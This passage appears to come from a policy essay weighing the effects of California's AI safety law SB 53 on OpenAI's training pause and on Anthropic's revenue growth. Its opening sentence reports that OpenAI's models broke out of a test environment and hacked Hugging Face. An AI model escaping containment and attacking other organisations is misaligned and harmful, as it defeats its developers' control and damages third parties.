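In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in August. Kahn reports that OpenAI attributed its new controls to the attack and to an unreleased model that posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's own safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so the law may have made the delay harder to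 avoid, but OpenAI might well have done the same without it.

By August 2026, eight months after California's AI safety law SB 53 took effect, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than seven times its rate at the end of 2025. Demand for the company's coding tools explains this growth much better than the law does, and that demand would have grown without the law. The timing alone therefore doesn't show that SB 53 enriched a large incumbent.
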